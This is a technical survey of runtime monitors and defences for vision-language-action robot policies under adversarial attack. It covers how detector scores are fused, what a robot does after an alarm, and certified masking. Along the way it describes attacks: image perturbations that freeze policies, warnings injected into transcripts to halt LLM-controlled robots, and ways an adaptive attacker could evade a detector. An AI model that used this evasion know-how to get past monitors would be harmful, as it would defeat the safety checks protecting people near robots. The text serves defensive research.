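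Once the robot is at work, an unusually high number of alarms gives some warning that the scene has changed or that an attack is under way, although the count alone cannot show which. If the true false-alarm rate is 8%, ten or more alarms in 50 clean episodes would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Software that automatically recalibrated on recent episodes would treat a changed scene and an attack alike, so an attacker who appeared often enough could push the threshold up until the attack passed as normal. Someone therefore has to confirm that new episodes are clean before they enter the calibration set.

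## Combining several scores into one alarm

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a score will miss attacks that barely change it. The action-anomaly score missed about four in five PGD-10 attacks on DeepThinkVLA, and the joint-sensor check may miss an attack that disguises an object but leaves the arm alone. A fused monitor combines two or more scores into one alarm so that each might catch attacks the others miss. How well it works depends on the scores and the rule for combining them, and adding a poor second score can make the monitor worse than the first score alone.

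### Four ways to merge two scores

With a weighted average, the monitor computes $wA + (1-w)B$ from scores $A$ and $B$ and compares the result with a single threshold. The "either" rule (a logical OR) gives each score its own threshold and raises an alarm if at least one score exceeds its threshold. The "both" rule (a logical AND) requires both scores to exceed their thresholds. With confirmation, $A$ raises alarms and $B$ can only cancel them. This is the "both" rule with a loose threshold for $B$, so $B$ cancels only alarms on inputs that look clearly clean. $B$ can be slow, since it needs to run only after $A$ has raised an alarm.

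The following invented scores show how the rules differ. The averaging rule uses a threshold of 0.6, and the "either" and "both" rules use 0.8 for each score. Under the confirmation rule, $A$ must exceed 0.8 but $B$ only 0.3.

| Episode | A | B | Average | Either | Both | A, confirmed by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.95 | 0.40 | alarm | alarm | – | alarm |
| Attacked | 0.70 | 0.70 | alarm | – | – | – |
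| Attacked | 0.30 | 0.85 | – | alarm | – | – |
| Attacked | 0.90 | 0.90 | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.10 | – | alarm | – | – |
| Clean | 0.75 | 0.55 | alarm | – | – | – |

The average catches an attack that raises both scores moderately, but it misses one where a low $A$ cancels out a high $B$. The "either" rule misses the first attack and catches the second. Each of these two rules catches three attacks and raises one false alarm. Confirmation catches two attacks and the "both" rule catches one, and neither raises a false alarm.

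*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports measured counts for a monitor of ordinary task failures, with no attacker. The monitor's detector uses the current image to estimate whether the task is going wrong. Its predictor also uses the policy's proposed movement to estimate whether the task is about to go wrong. Both had a nominal target of false alarms in 15% of successful episodes. The counts below come from one random seed on LIBERO's Long suite.

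| Rule | OpenVLA: failures flagged | OpenVLA: successes flagged | π0: failures flagged | π0: successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 45 of 75 | 14 of 75 | 47 of 60 | 2 of 90 |
| Predictor alone | 58 of 75 | 13 of 75 | 42 of 60 | 2 of 90 |
| Either | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 |
| Both | 41 of 75 | 6 of 75 | 38 of 60 | 1 of 90 |

The "either" rule is worthwhile on π0, where it catches four more failures than the better single score and raises one more false alarm. On OpenVLA it also catches four more failures, but it raises eight more false alarms, and balanced accuracy falls from 0.80 for the predictor alone to 0.77. Over all seeds and thresholds, the two were about equal on OpenVLA (0.764 for the predictor, 0.770 for "either"). Liu and colleagues still prefer the "either" rule because their main measure also rewards early warnings, and this rule fires as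 soon as one score does.

With OpenVLA, the two scores also tend to miss the same episodes. The detector missed 30 of the 75 failures and the predictor missed 17. If these misses were unrelated, the two would have had about 7 in common, but they had 13. Some overlap is expected, because the predictor uses the detector's features and passes its forecast through the detector's final layer.

### Why published comparisons disagree

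The "either" rule can have a false-positive rate as high as the sum of the two separate rates:

$$P(A \text{ or } B) \;\le\; P(A) + P(B)$$

Two scores calibrated to 15% each may therefore produce false alarms in up to 30% of clean episodes, and the OpenVLA counts above come to 28%. A builder who wants at most 8% overall could allow each score 4%, which keeps the total within 8% however the scores are related. The "both" rule never has a higher false-positive rate than the lower of its two scores' rates.

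*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes a monitor that uses the "both" rule, raising an alarm only when the image looks unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions are unusually scattered. With one type of threshold, this rule flagged 72% of failures and 16% of successes across five tasks, a balanced accuracy of 0.78. The "either" rule flagged 98% of failures but also 82% of successes, which lowered balanced accuracy to 0.58. Liu and colleagues found that "either" did better in three of their four combinations of policy and benchmark.

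These results don't really conflict, because neither comparison adjusted the thresholds to give the two rules equal false-positive rates. With fixed thresholds, the "either" rule always raises at least as many false alarms as the "both" rule, so it tends to look good when the separate thresholds are strict and bad when they are loose. *Failure Prediction at Runtime* also deliberately included altered scenes that the policy could still handle. An image score exceeds its threshold on many of those scenes, so it helps to have a second score that stays low and cancels the alarm.

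The two "both" rules also differ in timing. *Failure Prediction at Runtime* requires both scores to be high at the same time. Liu and colleagues' rule fires as soon as both scores have raised an alarm during the episode, even if those alarms are far apart.

The "either" rule makes sense when each detector covers a different kind of failure. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) uses it to combine STAC, which compares successive action chunks, with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is making progress. A robot can fail by moving erratically or by smoothly doing the wrong thing, and requiring both alarms would miss many cases of each. The rule also has no weights to tune, which suits a builder who has no recorded failures. For attacks, a builder might similarly pair the joint-sensor check with a score for repainted objects and let either one raise the alarm.

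### When a second score is worth having

A fair comparison holds the false-positive rate fixed. Suppose clean scores follow a bell curve and an attack raises score $A$ by 1.5 standard deviations. At a false-positive rate of 8%, $A$ alone detects 54% of attacks. The table gives the detection rate after adding a second score and resetting the thresholds to keep the combined alarm's false-positive rate at 8%.

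| Rule | B as good as A, with independent errors | B a copy of A | B unaffected by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Equal-weight average | 76% | 54% | 37% |
| Either | 65% | 54% | 43% |
| Both | 68% | 54% | 23% |

For the average, a short formula gives the combined separation between attacked and clean scores, in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{d_A + d_B}{\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}}$$

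Here $d_A$ and $d_B$ are how much the attack raises each score, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores' ordinary fluctuations. Two equally good, independent scores give $d = 3/\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.1, because their fluctuations partly cancel while their responses to the attack add up. With a correlation of 0.5, the detection rate falls from 76% to 63%. With a perfect correlation, the second score does not improve detection.

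The last column of the table shows why a builder shouldn't include a score just in case. A score that doesn't respond to the attack adds only noise. The threshold then has to rise to keep the false-positive rate at 8%, so the monitor misses attacks that $A$ alone would have caught. The "both" rule does worst, because the uninformative score blocks most of the correct alarms.

The one exception is a score that doesn't respond to attacks but fluctuates together with $A$. It can still be useful because the monitor can subtract it to cancel the shared fluctuation. For example, the monitor could take an action-anomaly score and subtract a measure of how erratic normal movement is at each stage of a task. An ordinary weighted average can't do this because its weights are never negative.

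Scores that err on different clean episodes may still fail together under attack. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined several separately developed detectors for image classifiers and found the combination ineffective, because altered images that fooled one detector often fooled the others. An attacker can prevent the alarm by keeping one score low under the "both" rule or confirmation, but has to keep both low under the "either" rule.

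### The fused monitor of Trinh and colleagues

Trinh and colleagues combined the action-anomaly score with the plan–action consistency score, and tested the result on DeepThinkVLA. At each step the monitor computes a weighted average:

$$s_t = \alpha\,(1-\phi_t) + (1-\alpha)\,\psi_t$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the consistency score of the current plan, and $\psi_t$ is the rank of the current command among clean commands. At $\alpha = 0$ the monitor uses only the actions, and at $\alpha = 1$ only the text. If the plan's consistency score is 0.85 and the command's rank is 0.98, equal weights give a combined score of 0.5 × (1 − 0.85) + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.565. The monitor raises an alarm if $s_t$ exceeds the threshold at any step.

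Actions were added because an altered image hardly affects the agreement between plan and instruction. Trinh and colleagues tried five weights, each with its own threshold meant to flag 8% of clean episodes. They ran the monitor on recorded episodes, 600 clean and 600 under white-box PGD-10 at 8/255, split evenly across the four LIBERO suites. The trigger rate is the share of attacked episodes that raised an alarm.

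| Weight on text, α | Clean episodes flagged | Trigger rate under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (actions alone) | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| 0.25 | 9.5% | 40.8% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 27.7% |
| 0.75 | 9.0% | 23.7% |
| 1 (text alone) | 3.7% | 4.2% |

With text alone, the monitor fired in about 25 of 600 attacked episodes and 22 of 600 clean ones, a difference well within chance. The text score therefore behaves much like the uninformative score in the worked example, and the trigger rate falls steadily as the text score's weight rises from 0.25 to 1.

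Raising the text weight from 0 to 0.25 instead increased detection, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 3.5% to 9.5%. Any detector catches more attacks if it is allowed more false alarms, so the increase may not mean that a little text helps. The target false-positive rate was the same at every weight, but the realised rates differed, so the table does not compare the weights at one operating point.

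A rough correction assumes that clean and attacked scores follow bell curves of equal width. At a false-positive rate of 8.5%, a monitor using actions alone would then flag about 34% of attacked episodes, compared with 27.7% for the equal-weight monitor. At 9.5%, it would flag about 36%, compared with 40.8% for the monitor with a text weight of 0.25. On this estimate, equal weighting made detection worse, and the smaller text weight may have improved it slightly. Trinh and colleagues tested no weights between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.25 and 0.5, so the best weight for detection could lie in either range.

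The three mixtures had realised false-alarm rates of 8.5–9.5%, close to the 8% target, while both single scores came out near 3.5%. If the true rate were 8%, a sample of 600 episodes would normally give between 6% and 10%, so chance is unlikely to explain the low rates. A likely cause is ties. Many plans get the same text score, and the action rank can't exceed 1. When many clean episodes share the highest score, a threshold flags either all of them or none, and may have no setting that gives a rate near 8%. Mixing the scores breaks these ties. A builder could avoid the problem for actions by using the Mahalanobis distance directly.

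Another result suggests that the monitor doesn't use all the information in its scores. In a separate set of PGD-10 runs on the Object suite, the equal-weight monitor reached a good AUROC of 0.895 but raised an alarm in only 14.0% of attacked episodes. In the main test, it flagged at least 10.7% of clean Object episodes. If the scores followed bell curves, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.895 would detect about 70% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 10.7%.

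The explanation may be that the alarm depends on the highest score in an episode. Even a clean episode usually contains a few commands ranked close to 1, so its peak is already high. An attack that makes the arm's movements odd throughout can barely raise that peak, but it would clearly raise the episode's average. If the AUROC ranked episodes by their averages, both results would make sense.

Averaging the fused score over a short window before applying the threshold might therefore detect more attacks. *Failure Prediction at Runtime* similarly sums each score over recent steps. Compared with judging single steps, this greatly reduced false alarms and only slightly delayed detection. Averaging over a window has not been tested on the fused monitor.

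At all five weights, the robot completed fewer tasks with this monitor than without it. Better detection alone would not make the monitor useful, because every alarm ends the episode.

### Learning the combination from attacked images

Trinh and colleagues set the weights by hand. If the builder has examples of attacks, a small network can learn to combine the scores instead. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) does this for CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector compares each image with 70 general descriptions of things such as animals, vehicles and food, and summarises the matches in 43 numbers. A small network trained on clean and attacked images turns these numbers into one score.

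They then removed groups of numbers to see what each contributed. The test used PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at a false-positive rate of 5% per image.

| Information given to the network | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Matches by category | 74.1% |
| … plus distance from clean images | 76.5% |
| … plus consistency among related descriptions | 84.0% |
| … plus stability under small shifts and blurring | 88.3% |
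| Categories, consistency and stability | 92.2% |
| All 43 numbers | 92.9% |

The second to fourth rows each add one group to the category matches. The groups complement each other, but their gains overlap. Consistency adds about ten percentage points to the categories alone, but only four once stability is included. The stability group requires the encoder to process three extra versions of every image, which raises the processing time from about 13 to 29 milliseconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The extra time could matter on a robot that needs a new decision many times a second.

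A learned combination can also lose much of its accuracy when the attacker takes it into account. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 0.989 against ordinary PGD. A separate comparison used a closely related encoder and an attack that also tried to evade the detector. The AUROC there was 0.824, still higher than the 0.684 to 0.741 of the four older detectors tested.

### VoteAlign: an average with a veto

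*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) combined averaging with confirmation and obtained far better results, though for an image-text model rather than a robot. Its detector also protects CLIP. The image passes through CLIP's encoder once, and three small networks, called heads, score the image from the encoder's activations. Two heads use the fourth, eighth and twelfth blocks of layers, and the third uses only the twelfth. Wan and Yang trained the heads on 8,000 pairs of images, each a clean image and its PGD-attacked version. The detector puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them.

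A linear support vector machine (SVM) then acts as the confirming detector. During training, an SVM finds the flat boundary that best separates two groups of examples, in this case clean and attacked images. For a new image it outputs a number $d(x)$, which is positive on the attacked side of the boundary. *VoteAlign* raises an alarm only if

$$\frac{h_1(x)+h_2(x)+h_3(x)}{3} > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad d(x) > 0$$

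where $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the rescaled head scores. The SVM can't raise an alarm by itself, so it helps only by removing false ones. Wan and Yang set $\tau$ on 50,000 clean images so that, with 95% confidence, the average alone would flag at most 0.1% of clean images. Adding the SVM can only lower that rate.

The main test used PGD-40, a 40-step attack limited to 3/255, and counted only the 3,066 attacks that turned a correct label into a wrong one. *VoteAlign* detected 99.97% of them, missing one, while the strongest existing detector, TTP, detected 95.56%, missing about 136. On 100,000 clean images, *VoteAlign* raised 27 false alarms and TTP raised 89. Because *VoteAlign* did better on both measures, the difference in false-positive rates doesn't make the comparison ambiguous, as it does for the fused monitor. The paper's abstract gives a smaller improvement in false alarms, from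 four to three, presumably on a smaller set of images.

Part of the advantage probably comes from training data, because *VoteAlign*'s heads were trained on thousands of PGD attacks, while TTP uses no attacked images for training. But *VoteAlign*'s detection also extends beyond the PGD attacks it was trained on. With the same threshold, it detected between 99.48% and 100% of attacks from five methods. The hardest was APGD-DLR, which uses a different objective from ordinary PGD, and TTP detected only 59.08% of those attacks.

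### What averaging and confirmation each contribute

Wan and Yang also tested the parts of their design separately. A single network that read all three depths missed about 2.0 attacks per run, and an average of three smaller networks that all read the same depths missed about 2.2. *VoteAlign*'s differing heads missed about 1.2. This is what one would expect if averaging helps only when the scores make different errors, but the gain is about one attack in 3,066.

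Confirmation had a much larger effect on false alarms. Over ten complete retrainings, adding the SVM removed 61.9% of the false alarms that the average alone would have raised, while missed attacks rose only from 1.6 to 1.8 per run. This is a good tradeoff, but it doesn't show that the system needs both detectors.

Wan and Yang allowed each version at most 30 false alarms and chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks. The average alone then missed 3.0 attacks per run, the combination missed 1.7, and the SVM alone, the simplest detector, missed 0.9. The differences are tiny, and Wan and Yang chose these thresholds on the test images, which a builder could not do. Even so, someone copying the design should try the SVM alone first.

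### How far the result carries over to robots

The five attacks in *VoteAlign*'s main comparison target only CLIP's classification, not the detector, and Wan and Yang limit their conclusion to attacks of this kind. The near-perfect detection rates therefore don't show how well the detector would handle an adaptive attacker, who could search for an image that changes the label while keeping $d(x)$ just below zero. This would cancel the alarm however high the heads' average rose. The gradient needed for this search would be easy to compute because the SVM's output is a simple function of CLIP's activations.

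*VoteAlign*'s small false-positive rate per image also adds up over a robot episode. If an episode had 300 independent frames, a rate of 0.027% per image would cause a false alarm in about 8% of clean episodes, and TTP's 0.089% would cause one in about 23%. Correlation between frames would probably lower both figures.

The extra computing time would be easy to accommodate. *VoteAlign* adds 2.62 milliseconds per image to ordinary CLIP classification, because the heads and the SVM reuse activations that the encoder has already computed. A robot policy's vision encoder produces similar activations, so a builder could attach heads and an SVM to it. The heads and SVM would need new training on attacked frames from that policy, chosen for disrupting the robot's movements rather than for changing a label.

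Wan and Yang tested *VoteAlign* on separate photographs, with no robot acting on the result. Their figures don't show whether it would detect an attack early enough to prevent a bad movement, or whether it would raise false alarms as a gripper moves through the scene and covers objects. A closed-loop test would have to measure both, and would also need a rule for what the robot does when the alarm sounds.

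## Choosing what the robot does after an alarm

After an alarm, Trinh and colleagues' fused monitor ends the episode, while Wang, Xu and Li's joint-sensor defence masks suspicious tokens and lets the robot continue. A builder can choose from at least five responses, each of which depends on something that the attack or the situation may have made unavailable.

| Response | What the robot does | What it needs |
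|---|---|---|
| Stop | ends the task | a resting state it can reach safely |
| Hold and wait | stays still until the images look normal | a fault that passes, and time |
| Slow down or replan sooner | makes smaller movements, or executes less of each action chunk | new images that are still mostly correct |
| Repair and continue | acts on a corrected image | a sensor the attack has not reached, or another way to find the damage |
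| Hand over | gives control to a person | someone who is free, and a safe state to wait in |

### Reaching a safe state in time

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) summarises. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 stops it but leaves the power on. An arm holding a full cup may need category 2, because its gripper could open if it lost power.

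A walking robot that loses power falls over. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, therefore have a separate controller bring the robot to a stable standing pose. Whether it gets there depends on the state $x$ in which the stop begins, so they define

$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = P(\text{reaches the resting pose in time, with no fall or collision} \mid x)$$

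They train a network to estimate this probability from simulated stops. The robot then stops on its own when the estimate falls below a chosen level, ideally before a safe stop becomes impossible. An attack alarm isn't timed this way and can sound in mid-stride, when stopping is more dangerous than taking another step. A builder would therefore want to check an estimate like this one before letting the alarm stop the robot.

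Some responses need time for a decision. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a design for drones and vehicles in which a fast detector checks the scene 20 times a second. After an alarm, a slower language model assesses whether the anomaly matters and selects a fallback, such as landing in a field. Until it finishes, the planner allows only movements that keep both the original route and the fallbacks within reach. The builder has to define the fallbacks in advance and know the longest time the model may take. The model works from a description of the camera image, so an altered image could also cause a wrong decision.

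Whether a robot can rely on handing control to a person depends on how often it requests help. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, a method in which the robot requests help when several copies of a policy disagree or when failure looks likely. The method sets its thresholds to fit the time the person has available. It returns control to the robot only when the robot's action matches the person's and the risk has fallen below a second threshold. False alarms also use up the person's time. If 50 robots each run ten episodes an hour, a false-positive rate of 8% per episode produces 40 needless requests an hour.

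### When stopping is what the attacker wants

Stopping can itself do harm, for example by halting a production line, interrupting surgery or leaving a vehicle stationary in traffic. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a white-box attack that makes the policy stop. The attack searches for an image change within 4/255 that makes the policy output its "do nothing" or "end of sequence" token. To make the image work for instructions the attacker hasn't seen, the search uses 20 instructions and rewords each to make freezing harder.

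On average, 76.2% of the attacked images froze the policy (95.4% on OpenVLA, 73.3% on SpatialVLA and 59.8% on π0). With PGD against a single instruction, only 17.0% did so on OpenVLA. These rates are per image, not per episode, and come only from simulation. A frozen robot can look as if it has finished its task, which may delay help. Its camera also stays where it was, so the same altered image keeps working. If a monitor responds to this attack by stopping the robot, the robot still ends up motionless, as the attacker intended.

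If the robot stops at every alarm, an attacker can halt it without access to the policy by showing the camera anything that triggers the detector. The probe of Horiba and colleagues flagged every frame that contained a patch of random noise, so a printed sheet of noise could probably halt a robot that stopped at that probe's alarms. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* treats halting and safety shutdown as a separate target for attack, and notes that researchers have studied many defences at this level but few direct attacks on it.

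Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, stopped simulated home robots by inserting short warnings, such as "smoke detected near battery", into their audio transcripts. Under the default instructions, the five most effective phrases stopped the robots in 67.6% of trials, averaged over four language models. Telling the models to distrust the audio lowered this to 11.7%, but each model then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. One model mostly stopped halting but kept acknowledging the warnings, which also held up the task.

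Setting a camera detector's threshold involves a similar trade-off. A higher threshold makes it harder to halt the robot with a harmless sticker, but it also lets more real attacks through. Calling a person at every alarm doesn't solve this, because people learn to ignore frequent false alerts. A builder can reduce the risk of needless stops by halting the robot only for faults it can't correct.

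### How ActFovea sorts faults and repairs images

*ActFovea*, the safeguard by Yu and colleagues, leaves the policy unchanged and uses camera images, joint readings and recent actions to decide whether to continue, correct the problem or stop.

It begins by marking the part of each image that matters for the movement. From the joint readings and the camera calibration, the program calculates where the gripper's grasping point appears. It then extrapolates the recent action to predict the point's path. A disk $M_c$ surrounds the current point, a corridor $M_\Gamma$ surrounds the path, and a safety margin $r_m$ widens both:

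$$M_t = \text{Dilate}(M_{c} \vee M_{\Gamma},\; r_m)$$

Everything outside this region is background. The program can produce a filtered copy of the image that plays down the background:

$$\tilde I_t = (1-\alpha B_t)\odot I_t + \alpha B_t \odot \mathcal{E}(I_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is 1 in the background and 0 in the protected region, $\mathcal{E}(I_t)$ is a blurred and partly grey version of the image, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a background pixel with value 200 in the original image and 100 in $\mathcal{E}(I_t)$ becomes 150. A pixel in the protected region near the gripper stays at 200, so a patch there would keep its full effect.

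The program then gathers evidence that image, joints and actions agree. It looks for the gripper in the image and compares its position with the calculated one. It also checks whether the gripper's movement in the image has the expected direction and size, whether the images lag behind the joints or repeat, and whether the joints moved as commanded. A weighted average of these checks gives a consistency value, and $r_t$ is one minus that value. The risk is

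$$R_t = \text{clip}\big(\beta\,\bar r_t + (1-\beta)\,r_t + p_t,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

where $\bar r_t$ is a running average and $p_t$ adds penalties for lag, missing cameras and calibration errors. Because of the running average, a single odd frame raises the risk less than several in a row.

Fixed rules sort the evidence into types of fault. A measurable lag indicates delayed images. A mismatch between the movement in the image and the joint readings indicates that the actions have drifted. A region that appears suddenly and keeps its size and position indicates an overlay. Images that repeat while the robot moves indicate a frozen feed, which the rules classify as beyond repair.

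Each repairable fault has its own treatment. For delayed images, the program shifts the picture toward the gripper's calculated position. For drifting actions, it leaves the images alone and relies on checking the actions. For an overlay, it tries to subtract the pattern. A pattern $Q$ with opacity $\alpha$ turns the true pixel $X$ into $P = \alpha Q + (1-\alpha)X$, so the program estimates

$$\hat X = \frac{P-\alpha Q}{1-\alpha}$$

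Suppose a white pattern (255) with 60% opacity covers a pixel with value 100. The camera image then shows 0.6 × 255 + 0.4 × 100 = 193, and the formula recovers the original value, (193 − 153)/0.4 = 100. The program estimates $Q$ and $\alpha$ by comparing the first covered frame with the last clean one.

Before the robot moves, the program scores the resulting action chunk on direction, size, smoothness and drift, ignoring the gripper command. For an overlay, it compares the first three movements computed from the original image with those computed from the repaired image. If they agree, it keeps the original chunk. Otherwise it uses the chunk from the repaired image only if the reconstruction looks reliable and that chunk scores well.

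The consistency monitor and the action check can each shrink the movement or shorten the chunk. If both shrink the movement, their scaling factors multiply, so factors of 0.8 and 0.5 leave 40% of the commanded movement. If both shorten the chunk, the shorter length applies. When the camera feed freezes, the program sets the arm's motion to zero, sometimes after one small step back, and keeps the last gripper command. Yu and colleagues call this response safe failure.

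### Which response suits which fault

Yu and colleagues tested *ActFovea* with π0 on all four LIBERO suites, with 2,000 episodes for each combination of method and disturbance. In the drift test, the policy's movements curved smoothly off course. In the delay test, both cameras ran three frames behind the joints. In the overlay test, a checker pattern appeared in both camera images after a short clean start. The table gives success rates.

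| Method | No disturbance | Action drift | Visual delay | Visual overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 93.0% | 83.1% | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| Clip and smooth every action | 82.2% | 70.4% | 70.2% | 30.9% |
| Hold when images are stale | 93.1% | 84.9% | 0.0% | 48.5% |
| Always replan sooner | 91.7% | 89.9% | 70.7% | 32.4% |
| *ActFovea* | 93.8% | 90.1% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| … without sorting faults | – | 87.5% | 80.5% | 41.7% |
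| … without the set of repairs | – | 87.5% | 84.0% | 16.0% |
| … without trying further repairs | – | 90.6% | 85.4% | 17.6% |
| … without checking actions | – | 81.9% | 78.5% | 92.1% |

None of the fixed responses helps with all three faults. Replanning sooner works as well as *ActFovea* against drift, because a new image soon corrects the robot's course, but it worsens performance under delay and overlay. Holding the robot still when images are stale reduces success under delay to zero, because a constant delay makes every image stale and the robot never resumes.

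The last four rows show that the parts of *ActFovea* also suit different faults. Without the action check, it does no better against drift than no safeguard, and it gains only 2.3 percentage points under delay. Under the overlay, however, success is 1.8 points higher without the check. The check may be rejecting some good repairs, but the difference is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

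Without the set of repairs, success under the overlay falls to 16.0%, compared with 49.3% with no safeguard. This is probably because the program still holds or slows the robot in response to the overlay but can't give the policy a usable image. A builder who copied the detection without the repair could therefore make the robot perform worse under the overlay than it would with no safeguard.

In a fourth test, both cameras repeated one frame until the episode ended. π0 alone completed 3.05% of these tasks. *ActFovea* completed none, but it brought all 2,000 episodes to a bounded stop, with an average of 2.0 small actions after detection. With holding and safe failure switched off, the robot took an average of 259.2 actions after detection. An attacker who can replay a frame can stop the robot at will, but stopping loses few completed tasks when the policy would fail about 97% of the time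 anyway.

Yu and colleagues label every other unsuccessful episode "unprotected". That includes all the episodes with the stale-image rule, which held the robot still at 96.55% of its decisions but never formally ended the task. The label therefore depends heavily on their definition of safe failure and doesn't measure danger. They also give no guarantee that the arm avoids collisions as it stops, and they don't test whether its final position is safe.

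These tests don't show that *ActFovea* withstands white-box attacks, because nobody optimised the overlays against π0 or the safeguard. The overlays were fixed patterns that appeared after a clean start, and the repair depends on those conditions. An opaque printed patch has an opacity of 1, so the repair formula would divide by zero, and the image contains nothing of the hidden scene to recover. If the patch is in view from the first frame, the program has no clean image for comparison. Under PGD-10, *ActFovea*'s evidence might hardly change, because the program tracks the visible gripper rather than the policy's internal features.

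### Repairing images with optimised patches

*RECLAIM*, by Zhu and colleagues, is a better guide to repair under attack, because its test patches were optimised and in view from the start. It needs no clean reference image and has no separate alarm. Every 20 steps it tries nine repairs, such as blurring, grey fill or filling in from the surroundings, on up to five suspicious regions. It chooses between repairs mainly by how much they reduce the policy's attention to the region, and partly by whether the policy becomes more certain of its action. If no repair qualifies, it leaves the image unchanged.

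It matters both that the defence compares possible repairs and that it keeps the chosen one from step to step. When Zhu and colleagues filled every suspicious region with grey without comparing alternatives, OpenVLA's success rate under attack fell from 52.9% to 7.1%. When they searched again at every step instead of carrying repairs over, it was 4.2%. A repair that keeps changing may disturb the policy almost as much as the patch does.

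Each full search causes a pause of about 5.9 seconds. Averaged over all decisions, the defence raises the time per decision from 265 to 549 milliseconds. A simulator can be paused during a search, but on a real table objects and people may move in the meantime. The robot would need to hold still safely during each search or carry on with an old repair.

Unneeded repairs also do harm. On the Long suite with a plain grey square in view, *RECLAIM* lowered success from 53.3% to 28.3% over 60 episodes. With a scrambled version of the patch, success fell from 43.3% to 18.3%. On clean images it fell from 50% to 30%, though with only 20 episodes per condition. The masking by Wang, Xu and Li did no measurable harm on clean images, so the damage done by a false alarm depends strongly on the repair.

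### Pausing, moving slightly and starting again

A robot can also try several responses in turn, starting with the least disruptive. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) did this on real arms in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*. When the camera image differed too much from those in normal runs, the robot paused for four to five seconds. If the anomaly persisted, it moved the arm by about two centimetres, in case a slightly different view helped. If that also failed, it returned the arm to a starting position similar to ones that had led to success.

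The first task was to reach a door handle while people blocked the view or the arm went off course. The policy alone failed in all 20 trials, and with staged recovery it succeeded in 15. Pausing worked in 3 of 48 attempts, the small movement in 3 of 45, and the restart in 9 of 42. These counts don't show how well each stage would work alone, since an obstruction had more time to disappear before a restart. The restart may also have corrected poor starting positions. Even without anomalies, this policy succeeded in only 16 of 25 trials, and its starting position strongly affected the outcome.

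On a second task, placing an object in a bowl, the general-purpose policy Octo succeeded in 12 of 25 disturbed trials without recovery and in 15 of 25 with it. That difference could easily be due to chance. Pausing rarely helped, possibly because the disturbances lasted five to eight seconds, longer than a single pause. A printed patch would outlast any pause, and a restart would help only if the patch no longer affected the policy from the robot's new position.

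The door-handle detector's published accuracy implies that it falsely flagged about 7.5% of normal frames. Motion blur often caused these false alarms. If the robot had ended the task at each alarm, false alarms would have stopped almost every episode. With staged recovery, a false alarm usually delayed the task instead. Missed detections were more serious, and most of the remaining failures came from unflagged collisions with the handle.

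*ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed order with a prediction. At each decision, without needing an alarm or threshold, the system compares three options: continue, move the camera and query the policy again, or plan a new grasp. For each option, a network predicts the scene 64 steps ahead and estimates how far the task will have progressed.

In simulation with π0.5, always planning a new grasp succeeded in 33.3% of episodes when the object had slipped, but only 10.0% when something blocked the view. Always moving the camera succeeded in 10.0% and 23.3%, respectively. *ForkCast* reached 33.3% and 26.7%, raising average success under the two faults from 13.3% to 30.0%. Always planning a new grasp averaged 21.7%, but each average covers only 60 episodes, so *ForkCast*'s lead may be chance. Each decision takes about 1.4 seconds of computing, plus the time to generate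 the options and move the camera to test other views. The tests used ordinary faults, not attacks. Because *ForkCast*'s predictions start from the same camera images that an attacker would alter, an attack could also lead it to choose the wrong response.

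## Defences that do not depend on an alarm: certified masking and retraining

Certified masking and retraining do not depend on an alarm, so they still apply when a detector misses an attack. Certified masking hides parts of every image and searches for an action that stays nearly the same whichever part is hidden. This gives a mathematical guarantee against patches up to a set size, but it requires many policy calls for each decision. Retraining adjusts the policy's weights so that an altered image disturbs its actions less. It adds no computation while the robot is operating, but it gives no guarantee.

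### Covering a patch whose position is unknown

*CertVLA*, which Lu, Peng and colleagues released in August 2026, is a certified defence, meaning it comes with a proof about every attack of a stated kind, including untried ones. The proof covers an attacker who changes one connected region of the image in any way, provided the region fits inside a $P \times P$ pixel square. The region may move between policy calls.

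The program doesn't know where the patch is, so it uses a grid of square masks, each of which overwrites one part of the image with a fixed value. Suppose the masks are $M$ pixels wide, a new one starts every $s$ pixels, and the grid reaches the edges of the image. At least one mask then covers the whole patch if

$$P \le M - s + 1$$

For example, take an image 224 pixels wide, with masks that are 61 pixels wide and start at pixels 0, 24, 48 and so on up to 168. The formula allows patches up to 61 − 24 + 1 = 38 pixels wide. The worst place for a patch to start is one pixel before a new mask. A 38-pixel patch that starts at pixel 23 ends at pixel 60, the last pixel of the first mask. A 39-pixel patch would end at pixel 61, which the first mask misses, and the second mask would miss the patch's first column because it starts at pixel 24. The same reasoning applies vertically, so with eight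 positions in each direction, the full set has 64 masks.

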